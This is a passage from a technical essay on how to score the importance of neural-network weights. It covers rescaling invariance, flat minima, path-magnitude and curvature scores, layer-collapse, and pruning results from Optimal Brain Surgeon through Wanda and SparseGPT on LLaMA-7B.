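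If the two inputs are always equal, every entry of the normalized matrix is one, and no method based on these derivatives can split the paths. This may not be a failure, because separate mechanisms would require some input that uses one path without the other, and the data contains no such input.

Two paths can be linked in JᵀJ even when their signals are independent. The link disappears only if E[x₁x₂] is zero, and because signals that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, that requires the two signals never to be active on the same example. Independent signals that are each active some of the time are sometimes active together, so their average product is positive.

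Equal eigenvalues cause a different problem. The a path has the eigenvalue 8 · E[x₁²] and the b path 100.01 · E[x₂²], so the two are equal when the mean square of x₁ is about 12.5 times that of x₂. Any linear combination of the two eigenvectors is then also an eigenvector, so a program may return two eigenvectors that each involve all four weights. The blocks of zeros in JᵀJ would still show which weights belong to each path, but only because no weight belongs to both.

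Such blocks do not appear when a weight lies on more than one path. In f = (x₁a + x₂b) · c, the derivative for c is x₁a + x₂b, which depends on both inputs. If a, b and c are positive, a = b, and the inputs are again independent values of +1 and −1, the normalized entry between c and either of the other weights is about 0.71, while the entry between a and b is 0. Grouping c with only a or only b separates it from the other weight, so no division of these three weights into separate groups matches the computation.

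## Rescaling a network without changing what it computes

Doubling one weight in a chain and halving another leaves the product alone. Networks with ReLU have the same freedom, because a positive factor passes straight through a ReLU:

ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z) for any λ > 0

In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ makes its output λ times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same input as before. Doing this to every unit in a layer with the same λ multiplies that layer's weights and biases by λ and divides the next layer's weights by λ. Each hidden unit can also have its own λ, so every ReLU network belongs to a large family of networks with different weights and identical outputs. This rescaling does change the output with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models.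 But when two weight matrices have no nonlinearity between them, one can still be multiplied by λ and the other divided by λ without changing the output.

The size of a weight is therefore partly arbitrary, and so is the size of its gradient. If a weight's importance is defined by what the network computes, a score that changes under rescaling cannot measure it.

### How each score responds

Let u be the weights entering a unit and v the weights leaving it. Rescaling does not change the function, so it does not change the loss either:

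L(λu, v/λ) = L(u, v)

Differentiating both sides with respect to one entry of u gives λ times the rescaled network's gradient on the left and the original gradient on the right, so the new gradient is 1/λ times the old one. Differentiating again gives a factor of 1/λ² for the Hessian diagonal. The weight itself is multiplied by λ, so these factors cancel in gradient times weight and in curvature saliency. Ablating the weight to zero has the same effect before and after rescaling, because zero times λ is zero.

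The three-weight chain (0.5, 1, 4) becomes (2, 1, 1) if we multiply w₁ by 4 and divide w₃ by 4. The output stays at 2, but four of these six scores change:

| Score | Factor for an incoming weight | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | λ | 0.5 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 1 |
| Raw gradient of the output | 1/λ | 4 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 0.5 → 2 |
| Hessian diagonal at a perfect fit | 1/λ² | 16 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 0.25 → 4 |
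| Gradient times weight, on the output | 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Curvature saliency | 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Logarithmic share, from a reference of 1 | none | −1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

Rescaling turns the first weight from the smallest into the largest, and its gradient from the largest into the smallest. Ranking by size, which tailcalled prefers, is therefore as arbitrary as the gradient ranking it was meant to correct. The logarithmic shares, which had followed size, also change, and w₃ loses all its credit. Zero is the only reference value that rescaling doesn't change. A reference from an earlier checkpoint works only if the checkpoint is rescaled in the same way.

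The score based on a layer's own output is the squared weight times the sum of the weight's squared inputs. Rescaling a unit multiplies this score by λ² for all the unit's incoming weights and leaves it unchanged for the outgoing weights. Rescaling therefore preserves the ranking of weights that enter the same unit, but can change the ranking of weights that enter different units.

Raw derivatives are still the right way to answer questions about the stored weights themselves, such as how much rounding them can change the output. If a chip rounds each weight with an error of up to 0.01, the output of (0.5, 1, 4) can be off by about 0.065 and that of (2, 1, 1) by about 0.05, even though the two networks compute the same function.

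### Sharp and flat minima

Researchers ran into the same difficulty in predicting how well a network would do on new data. The idea that networks generalize better at flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights move a little, goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling can make this measure arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

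Their argument needs only one positive entry γ on the Hessian's diagonal. Multiplying the layer that contains the weight by a small α changes that entry to γ/α². In the chain at a perfect fit, the only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of the output gradient, which is 20.25 for (0.5, 1, 4) and 9 for (2, 1, 1). For (0.005, 1, 400) it is about 160,000, though the output is still 2. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. If r eigenvalues are nonzero and the smallest layer has n weights, r − n of them can be made to exceed any chosen bound.

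Another measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues show that this measure is unreliable by shrinking the first layer until its length is ε. Setting that layer to zero then moves the weights a distance of ε, so the neighbourhood contains a network that gives the same output for every input. They could not find a similar construction for a version of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

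They also worked out how the Hessian changes when the same network is described by different parameters. If the weights are a function of new parameters, and G is the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to them, the Hessian at a minimum becomes GᵀHG. If the new parameters are logarithms, s_j = ln |w_j|, the derivative of the output with respect to s_j is w_j · ∂f/∂w_j, which is gradient times weight. The second derivative of the loss at a minimum is h_jj w_j², which is twice the curvature saliency. Rescaling adds ln λ to some of the logarithms and subtracts it from others, which doesn't change these derivatives. The two invariant scores are therefore ordinary derivatives when changes in the weights are measured in percent, and the reversed ranking in the chain comes from the choice of units rather than from the use of derivatives.

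Dinh and colleagues drew a similarly limited conclusion, that flatness means little until one specifies the parameters. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still finds strong reasons to favour flat minima, although both sharp and flat models could generalize perfectly in its synthetic tasks.

### Scores built from paths

One can also build invariance into a score from the start. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) multiply the weights along each path that leads through a network to its outputs. Rescaling a unit multiplies one factor of this product by λ and divides the next by λ, so the product stays the same. The path-magnitude of a weight is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all the paths that use it. For the two side-by-side chains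 with a = (2, 2) and b = (0.1, 10), this gives 4, 4, 1 and 1, the same as ablation with both inputs at 1.

Deleting a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes, times the largest input or 1, whichever is greater. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 10⁵³ paths according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), too many to compute the sum path by path. One can instead compute every path-magnitude at once by replacing each weight with its absolute value, computing the total over all paths in one forward pass, differentiating that total, and multiplying each derivative by its weight. This is gradient times weight again, applied to an altered network.

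Gonon and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pruned the network once, reset the surviving weights to their values after five passes through the data, and retrained. In some runs, they first multiplied each channel (the convolutional counterpart of a unit) in some layers by a random choice of 1, 128 or 4,096 and compensated for this in the next layer. Before pruning, the network classified 67.7% of test images correctly.

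| Weights removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-magnitude, rescaled or not | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| Weight size, not rescaled | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Weight size, rescaled | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Random rescaling ruins pruning by weight size at high pruning levels, but the factors are extreme and would have to be applied deliberately. On the trained network without rescaling, ranking by size did slightly better than the invariant path-magnitude score at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Path-magnitude also ignores the data, so it counts paths through units that never switch on.

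The same paper proves that curvature saliency is invariant but points out that the usual estimate of it is not. To avoid computing the whole Hessian, programs draw a vector v of random signs, compute Hv, and multiply the result by v entry by entry. The average over many draws gives the Hessian diagonal. But with a single draw of v = (1, 1, 1), the estimated saliencies for the chain (0.5, 1, 4) are 3.25, 6.5 and 26, although the true value is 2 for each. After rescaling to (2, 1, 1), the same draw gives 10, 5 and 5, so the top-ranked weight changes from w₃ to w₁. Averaging over all eight sign vectors would give 2 for every weight in both networks, so an experiment that relies on one or a few draws may be testing a score that lacks the invariance of the exact formula.

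Rescaling also affects how a network learns, because gradient descent updates the weights themselves. *Path-conditioned training* uses this by looking for the rescaling that makes ordinary gradient descent most closely approximate descent on the path products. A much simpler experiment shows how strong the effect can be.

### Weights that matter more as they shrink

Natural importance is the exact change in loss when weights return to a reference value. Li and colleagues compared it with two substitutes: magnitude importance, which is the sum of the squared weights in a set, and Hessian importance, which is the sum of h_jj w_j², twice the curvature saliency.

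Li and colleagues started with linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of features. Suppose we convert a length feature from metres to centimetres. The feature becomes 100 times larger, its best weight becomes 100 times smaller, and that weight's magnitude importance falls by a factor of 10,000, although every prediction stays the same. They prove that natural and Hessian importance do not change for the model with the lowest expected loss. If the features are uncorrelated, these two measures are also proportional to each other.

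This invariance fails for models with more weights than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one, and rescaling the features changes which one is shortest. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,000 weights and 600 examples. They made the first 100 weights matter most and multiplied the features of those weights by ½, 1 or 5.

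With a factor of 5, pruning by Hessian importance did better at every pruning level than with a factor of 1, because training learns large features more easily. Pruning by magnitude failed badly when only a few weights were kept, because the weights that mattered were small. With a factor of ½, both methods did worse than with a factor of 1, and pruning by Hessian importance did worse than pruning by magnitude. A measure that doesn't change when a finished model is rescaled can therefore still give worse results if the scale used in training led to a worse model.

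In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs. They drew standard random starting weights, then multiplied the input layer by λ and divided the output layer by λ, so the choice of λ didn't change the function the network computed before training. They trained each network until it fitted the data or had made 150 passes through it.

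Training hardly changed the magnitudes, so a layer that began large ended large. Hessian importance rose with λ in both layers, but the ratio between the layers stayed roughly constant. For natural importance they used the starting weights as the reference, because setting a whole layer to zero would silence any network. This measure moved against magnitude: the larger the input layer, the less the loss rose when they put it back to its starting values. At large λ the shrunken output layer had done most of the learning. (One passage of the paper names the layers the other way round, which contradicts its own lemma and the measured trend for the input layer.)

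A network that computes w₁ · w₂ starts at (10, 0.1), with an output of 1, and is trained towards a target of 2 with very small steps. The gradient for w₂ starts out 100 times that for w₁, so w₂ changes far more, and training ends at about (10.0015, 0.2). Resetting w₂ to 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.5, while resetting w₁ to 10 raises it by less than one ten-millionth. The raw gradient correctly ranks the two weights here by how much their learned changes matter, because gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Ablation still ranks them equally, because setting either weight to zero makes the output zero.

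Li and colleagues generalize this in a theorem they call "larger Hessian wins more". Split the weights into groups, such that training any one group alone could bring the loss to zero. For group i, let L_i be an upper limit on how fast its loss gradient changes as its own weights change. Let μ_i be a lower limit on its steepness, so that the squared length of its gradient is at least 2μ_i times the loss. For a group whose curvature is positive in every direction, these are roughly its largest and smallest curvatures. Now compare the group with the whole network:

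κ_i = L_i / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … )

With small enough steps, the group's natural importance at the end of training is at most 8κ_i² times the initial loss, and that of all the other weights together is at least 1 − 8κ_i² − 4κ_i times the initial loss. If κ_i is 0.01, for example, the group's importance is at most 0.08% of the initial loss and the other weights' is at least 95.9%. Once κ_i exceeds about 0.35, the upper limit on the group's importance is larger than the initial loss and rules out little.

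In the digit network, the input layer's curvature falls as 1/λ² and the output layer's rises as λ². The input layer's κ therefore falls as 1/λ⁴. The limit on the layer's importance falls as 1/λ⁸, so doubling λ cuts it by a factor of 256. The assumptions suit very wide networks, in which each layer could fit the data alone and the weights stay close to their initial values.

Li and colleagues also pruned the trained networks, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained. Magnitude pruning was competitive with pruning by Hessian importance only at λ = 1, where the two layers have weights of similar size. At large λ, magnitude pruning removed the entire output layer, and at small λ it removed the entire input layer. Pruning by Hessian importance stayed stable throughout. It measures each weight from zero rather than from its starting value, so it doesn't track which layer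 learned, but zero is the more useful reference for deciding what to delete.

### The conservation law and empty layers

An invariant score can empty a layer too, and the reason follows from rescaling itself. Since f(λu, v/λ) does not depend on λ, its derivative with respect to λ is zero. At λ = 1 this says

Σ u_j · ∂f/∂u_j − Σ v_k · ∂f/∂v_k = 0

which is the conservation law of Tanaka and colleagues for one hidden unit. Since every layer of a fully connected network without biases has the same total, a layer with many weights must divide it among more of them, and its average score is lower. In the digit network, the input layer has 802,816 weights and the output layer 10,240, so the average input weight scores 78 times lower.

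A network with one input, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has 100, 10,000 and 100 weights in its three layers. If all the weights within a layer are equal and positive, and the output is 1, each weight in the first and last layers scores 0.01 and each weight in the middle layer scores 0.0001. Keeping only the 200 highest-scoring weights therefore removes the entire middle layer. The output is then zero for every input, although three connected weights, one in each layer, would have been enough to carry a signal.

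These scores are all correct. Deleting one middle weight lowers the output by 0.0001, and deleting all 10,000 lowers it by 1, the sum of their scores. The failure comes from scoring only once. Deleting half of the middle weights, evenly spread, lowers the output to 0.5. The remaining middle weights still score 0.0001, but the outer weights now score 0.005, because each lies on half as many paths. If the engineer keeps rescoring as the deletions continue, the gap between the scores shrinks, and all the scores are equal when 100 middle weights are left.

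Pruning can remove every weight in a layer, which Tanaka and colleagues call layer-collapse. They observed it when they pruned VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers of weights, before training. SNIP, which scores each weight by the absolute value of gradient times weight, emptied the layer with the most weights. So did GraSP, which replaces the gradient with the product of the Hessian and the gradient. Absolute values do not obey the conservation law exactly, but a layer's average score was still inversely proportional to its size. Methods that don't use derivatives also caused layer-collapse. Magnitude pruning emptied the widest layers first, and random pruning emptied the smallest first.

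Their remedy, SynFlow, uses scores that are never negative and obey the law exactly. In a fully connected network without biases, these scores are the path-magnitudes that Gonon and colleagues later studied. SynFlow removes weights in 100 rounds and rescores the remaining weights after each. A round can empty a layer only if the scores it removes add up to at least that layer's total, so the method is safe as long as each round removes less than that. Tanaka and colleagues prove that, under this condition, SynFlow never empties a layer if removing a different set of the same number of weights would avoid it.

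Across 12 combinations of image networks and datasets, SynFlow gave better accuracy than SNIP, GraSP, magnitude and random pruning once fewer than about one weight in 32 remained. With more weights left, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, only SynFlow could prune to the theoretical minimum of one weight per layer without losing a whole layer. Rescoring helped SNIP too, but SNIP still lost a layer long before that point.

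Batch normalization complicates the law by shifting and scaling each unit's signal to a fixed mean and spread across a batch of examples. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by λ then has no effect, even if the next layer's weights stay the same, so the scores of those incoming weights add up to zero. SynFlow's scores are never negative, so they would all be zero. To avoid this, SynFlow computes them with the network in evaluation mode, where batch normalization uses stored averages.

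### What training does to the imbalance

The chain (0.5, 1, 4) is an arbitrary example, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at the rate −∂L/∂w_j, so half its square changes at the rate −w_j · ∂L/∂w_j. In a chain, w_j · ∂L/∂w_j is the same for every weight. The squares therefore all change at the same rate, and every difference w_i² − w_j² keeps its starting value.

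Suppose a chain starts at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and learns to output 2. Under the conservation law, its only possible positive end point is about (1.245, 1.257, 1.277). The smallest weight still has the largest gradient, but that gradient is now only 2.5% larger than the largest weight's, down from three times as large at the start. For a chain to end at (0.5, 1, 4), where w₃² − w₁² is 15.75, w₃ must have started at 3.97 or more, so gradient flow from small weights never reaches tailcalled's severe cases.

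Real training departs from gradient flow, mostly in ways that reduce the imbalance between weights. With steps of finite size η, the difference of squares changes by η² times the difference of the squared gradients, which increases the smaller weight relative to the larger one. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks the difference of squares exponentially. Adam, a popular method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, moves all weights at nearly the same speed. If the speeds were exactly equal, the example would end near (1.16, 1.26, 1.36), where the gradients differ by 17%.

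The same law applies to whole layers of a fully connected network, so the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer. Tanaka and colleagues derive this result, which they credit to Du, Hu and Lee. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average squared weight in each layer moved closer to being inversely proportional to the layer's size. They suggest this is why repeated rounds of training and pruning by magnitude avoid layer-collapse.

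However, gradient flow also preserves an imbalance, and standard starting weights are not small in the sense required for balance. In the digit network at λ = 1, the squared weights entering a hidden unit initially add up to about 2, and those leaving it to about 0.02. Li and colleagues found that the final magnitudes closely matched the initial ones, even after they had made the layers very unequal. For wide networks, then, balance depends on the starting weights, and training does little to create it.

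The law does not ensure that gradients correctly rank single entries of a matrix. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights 3 and 0.1 and one outgoing weight of about 3. The unit is balanced, because 3² + 0.1² is very close to the square of the outgoing weight. When both inputs are 1, the gradient of the output is 3 for both incoming weights, since each gradient is the outgoing weight times an input. But deleting the weight of 3 lowers the output by 9, while deleting the weight of 0.1 lowers it by 0.3. Because these weights are side by side and not in a chain, the raw gradient does not reverse their order, but it is the same for both. Gradient times weight gives 9 and 0.3, which match the effects of deleting them.

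## Pruning experiments

Trained networks have too many weights to delete each one separately and compare the damage with its importance score, so engineers usually test a scoring method by pruning with it. They score every weight, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero and measure how much the loss rises. Often they then retrain the remaining weights, and they may repeat the whole cycle many times. To compare two scoring methods, they remove the same share of the weights (the sparsity) with each and see which pruned network performs better.

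A pruning experiment tests whether a network can work without the lowest-ranked weights, but not whether the remaining weights are in the right order. If an engineer deletes the lower half, a ranking with the upper half in reverse order produces the same pruned network as a perfect ranking. The pruned network also does not show which weights work together. Retraining weakens the test further because it can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removal of important ones.

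### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

LeCun and colleagues tested curvature saliency on their digit-reading network, which had 2,578 free weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same plot. The predicted rise in error matched the measured rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. LeCun and colleagues attributed the divergence after that point to interactions between weights and to terms beyond the second order. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 weights before its error changed much.

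Hassibi and Stork, who published Optimal Brain Surgeon in 1993, kept the interactions. They asked how much it costs to delete weight q if all the other weights may move to compensate. That means making ½δᵀHδ as small as possible while holding δ_q at −w_q, and the solution is

cost of deleting w_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

Here [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian, and e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. If the weights don't interact, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq and the estimated increase in loss from removing weight q equals the curvature saliency.

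Suppose two weights, both equal to 1, multiply nearly identical inputs, and the rows of the Hessian H are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Each weight has a curvature saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight and raises the second to 1.9, which offsets most of the effect of the deletion, so the predicted increase in loss is only 0.095.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights in every case. On the MONK's problems, three small classification tasks, it removed 90%, 76% and 62% of the weights from networks trained with weight decay. But these networks were tiny, and for a million weights the inverse Hessian would have a trillion entries. The method's adjustments can also fail when it replaces one factor of a product with another, as in the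 three-weight chain.

### Agreement with exact removal

Later researchers often scored whole filters instead of single weights. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. Deleting filters speeds up a network on ordinary hardware. A network also has few enough filters that researchers can remove each one in turn and compare its score with the exact change in loss.

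The first-order expansion is the most common way to estimate how pruning changes the loss, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023). In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues tested it on three large networks trained on ImageNet. They defined a filter's importance as the squared change in loss when the filter is removed. To estimate it, they put one of Mozer and Smolensky's gates on each filter and squared the gradient with respect to the gate. They also tried multiplying each weight in a filter by its gradient and summing the squares of the products.

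The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with exact removal. This correlation compares only the order of the filters. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the gate, squared | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Gradient times weight, squared and summed | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
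| Size of the filter's weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

Both derivative scores come much closer to the true order than weight size does. This is strong evidence that first-order estimates can rank parts of a deep network, although it comes from removing one filter at a time, not single weights.

The correlation depended heavily on the gate's position. In a smaller ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalization and 0.275 with the gate before it. This is probably because batch normalization undoes any partial scaling of its input, so the slope is close to zero even though closing the gate completely would delete the signal.

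A long-standing difficulty is that the loss gradient, averaged over all examples, vanishes when training has converged. The gradients on single examples usually don't vanish, but they point in different directions and cancel in the average. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* therefore takes the absolute value of the first-order term, y, on each example before averaging. If y is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average of |y| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Molchanov and colleagues saw the cancellation directly when they summed gradient times weight over a large set of weights before squaring, and the correlation with the measured effect of removing them became very low.

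### Within a layer and between layers

A score can rank feature maps well within each layer but poorly across layers. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* shows this for VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 feature maps, fine-tuned to recognize 200 bird species. The first-order score multiplies each feature map by its gradient. Within layers, its average correlation with the effect of actually removing each map was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for curvature saliency and 0.27 for weight size. Across all layers, the correlation was only 0.14 for the first-order score, compared with 0.65 for curvature saliency. Dividing each first-order score by the L2 norm of its layer's scores raised the correlation across all layers to 0.73.

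Part of the problem may be that this version of the score averages over the positions in a feature map, whereas the first-order effect of removing the map is the sum over them. Map sizes differ between layers, so the raw scores estimate different multiples of the damage in different layers.

The same correction was not enough for AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet. Within layers, the first-order score, curvature saliency and weight size all scored 0.57 to 0.58. Across layers, curvature saliency reached 0.72 and weight size 0.67, while the first-order score reached only 0.55 after the correction. So weight size is sometimes a better guide than the first-order score, and the strong results for ResNet-101 don't hold for every network and every version of the score.

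Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found that the ranking from a first-order score was partly reversed when they pooled the layers. They trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and measured how much test accuracy fell when they deleted each neuron in three hidden layers of five neurons. They compared this fall with several scores, including the average of |a · ∂L/∂a|, where a is the neuron's activation. Their own measure, vulnerability, is the share of the information about the correct digit that is lost when the neuron is removed but the others in its layer remain.

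| Score | First layer of five | Second | Third | All 150 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| First-order score | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |

The correlation pooled across layers can be negative even though the correlation within each of the three layers is positive. This happens if removing a neuron does the least damage in the layers with the highest scores. The within-layer correlations are also weak, and only the third layer's is statistically significant.

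These networks were a hard case for derivatives because Gutknecht and colleagues rounded the activations to eight levels and most neurons were saturated, or near the flat ends of their activation function. The experiment also measured accuracy, while the first-order score estimates a change in loss. Loss can rise without changing accuracy, as when a wrong answer becomes slightly more wrong.

### Deleting many weights at once

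The two weights with nearly identical inputs also show why scores for single deletions don't add up. Their curvature saliencies of 0.5 sum to 1, but deleting both raises the quadratic loss by

½(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9

Optimal Brain Surgeon's two estimates of the loss increase sum to only 0.19, a tenth of the true increase, because each is calculated as if the other weight remained and could be adjusted to compensate. If the weights were 1 and −1, their effects would nearly cancel and deleting both would raise the loss by just 0.1, but the curvature saliencies would still sum to 1.

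As more weights are deleted, the interactions between them soon outnumber their individual effects. Deleting 1,000 weights involves 1,000 individual effects and 499,500 pairwise interactions. *OrthoReg* (2020) argues against adding up filter scores because doing so ignores these interactions, and filters within a layer tend to produce highly correlated outputs. Scores that don't use derivatives have the same weakness. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ranks neurons by information-theoretic measures and finds these measures inadequate in layers where neurons mostly duplicate one another or carry information only in combination.

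Even exact importance scores can give a poor pruning order. Molchanov and colleagues measured the true effect of removing each filter in ResNet-18, then deleted filters in that fixed order. This did clearly worse than remeasuring the effects after every round of deletions. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* reports that deleting feature maps from VGG-16 in order of their signed effect, starting with those whose removal lowered the training loss most, gave lower accuracy than starting with those whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. A map whose removal lowers the loss a lot still strongly affects the rest of the network, and the benefit may not last through the next deletion.

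In the ResNet-18 experiment, curvature saliency pruned poorly even though its squared values had a correlation of 0.90 with exact removal. This happened because the original method uses signed values. The Hessian diagonal of a deep network has some negative entries, so the method deletes the weights or filters with those entries first.

The usual remedy is to delete a few weights, rescore the rest and repeat, as SynFlow does to avoid layer-collapse. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step, its error after retraining was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed them 100 at a time and 22.6% for the original network.

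Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, studied pruning individual weights over many rounds. A Taylor expansion of the loss is inaccurate when a large share of the weights is deleted at once. Increasing the number of rounds from one to 140 greatly reduced the damage to the loss for both first-order and second-order scores. With a single round, pruning by curvature saliency made the loss diverge in all five runs.

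They also tried adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to each weight's score, which made the method less likely to delete large weights, since deleting those means a longer step. If λ is very large, the penalty outweighs the original score and the method becomes pruning by magnitude. This suggests that magnitude pruning works as well as it does partly because it deletes the chosen number of weights with the shortest possible step.

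### What retraining hides

Laurent and colleagues then tested whether a better estimate of the loss leads to a better network. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and pruned them using different numbers of rounds and different penalties. The table gives the best result for each score, measured as the percentage-point rise in validation error.

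| Network and sparsity | Magnitude, no retraining | Gradient times weight, no retraining | Magnitude, retrained | Gradient times weight, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, 98.85% | 72.1 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| VGG11, 95.6% | 56.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18, 95.6% | 74.1 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before retraining, gradient times weight was far ahead. After retraining, little of that lead remained, and in ResNet-18 it was smaller than the variation between runs. The best score that added curvature to the gradient term did about as well as the gradient term alone, both before and after retraining.

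Across all their individual pruned networks, Laurent and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation between the loss increase right after pruning and the final error. It was 0.67 for the digit network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. In the two larger networks, the difference in training loss between magnitude pruning and the best second-order score disappeared after one pass through the training data.

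Even after retraining, deleting weights at random at these sparsities left the digit network with an error of 47%, while the CIFAR-10 networks stayed at 90%, equivalent to guessing among ten classes. Networks pruned with any of the sensible scores avoided such failures. Final accuracy therefore separates sensible scores from random deletion, but it differs little among the sensible scores.

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested the same question on a much larger range of networks, training about 37,000 models. They use "oracle pruning" to mean choosing the deletion that raises the training loss least, the ideal that derivative scores are meant to approximate. In their standard setting, they deleted half the filters in each layer, in many different combinations. They then checked whether the combinations with the lowest loss right after pruning also gave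 the best networks after retraining.

Feng and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of pruned networks that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They called oracle pruning valid only if the correlation was stronger than 0.2 and statistically significant. The correlation was negligible from ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 upwards. They attribute this to the growing difficulty of the tasks, and argue that researchers should take retraining into account when they design a score.

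If a network recovers through retraining after losing a weight, the weight may still have been important before the deletion, since other weights may have learned to replace it. So if magnitude pruning works as well as a derivative score after retraining, that is only weak evidence against the derivative score as an estimate of how much each weight mattered before pruning. But it is good evidence that someone who plans to retrain anyway gains little from a more accurate estimate.

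### Pruning language models one layer at a time

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that many pruning methods try to avoid it, which makes the ranking of weights matter more. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, avoid sending gradients back through the whole model. They run sample text through it, record the inputs to each layer, and choose deletions that change that layer's outputs as little as possible.

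For a single output of a layer, let X be the table of recorded inputs, with one column for each token. Changing the weights by δ changes the outputs by a total squared error of

δᵀXXᵀδ

This is exactly quadratic, because the weights that feed one output multiply separate inputs and the layer adds up the results. Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula is therefore exact here, and the mistake from the three-weight chain cannot occur. The error added by deleting w_q and adjusting the other weights to compensate is w_q² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_qq. All the outputs of a layer share the same XXᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this matrix has about 17 million entries, and a computer can easily invert it. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* uses this approach with further shortcuts, and adjusts the surviving weights as it goes.

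Wanda ignores the interactions and makes no adjustments. It ranks weights by the layer-output score described earlier, the squared weight times the sum of its squared inputs. The formula above reduces to this score when XXᵀ is diagonal. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so rescaling a unit cannot change which weights Wanda removes.

Researchers usually measure the damage from pruning by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced Wanda and tested it by deleting half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining. The perplexity was 5.68 before pruning, 17.29 after pruning by magnitude, 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT.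 Wanda did much better than magnitude pruning because it also accounts for the size of the inputs, while SparseGPT, which accounts for interactions between weights as well, did only slightly better than Wanda at this sparsity.

A layerwise score does not measure whether later layers use an output, so it protects useless outputs as much as vital ones. A gradient from further along the model can provide that information. *Wanda++* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, but backpropagates through only one block of layers at a time. It reports perplexities up to 32% better than Wanda's. The method also tunes the remaining weights in each block, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the gradient score alone.

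### A single weight that a model cannot lose

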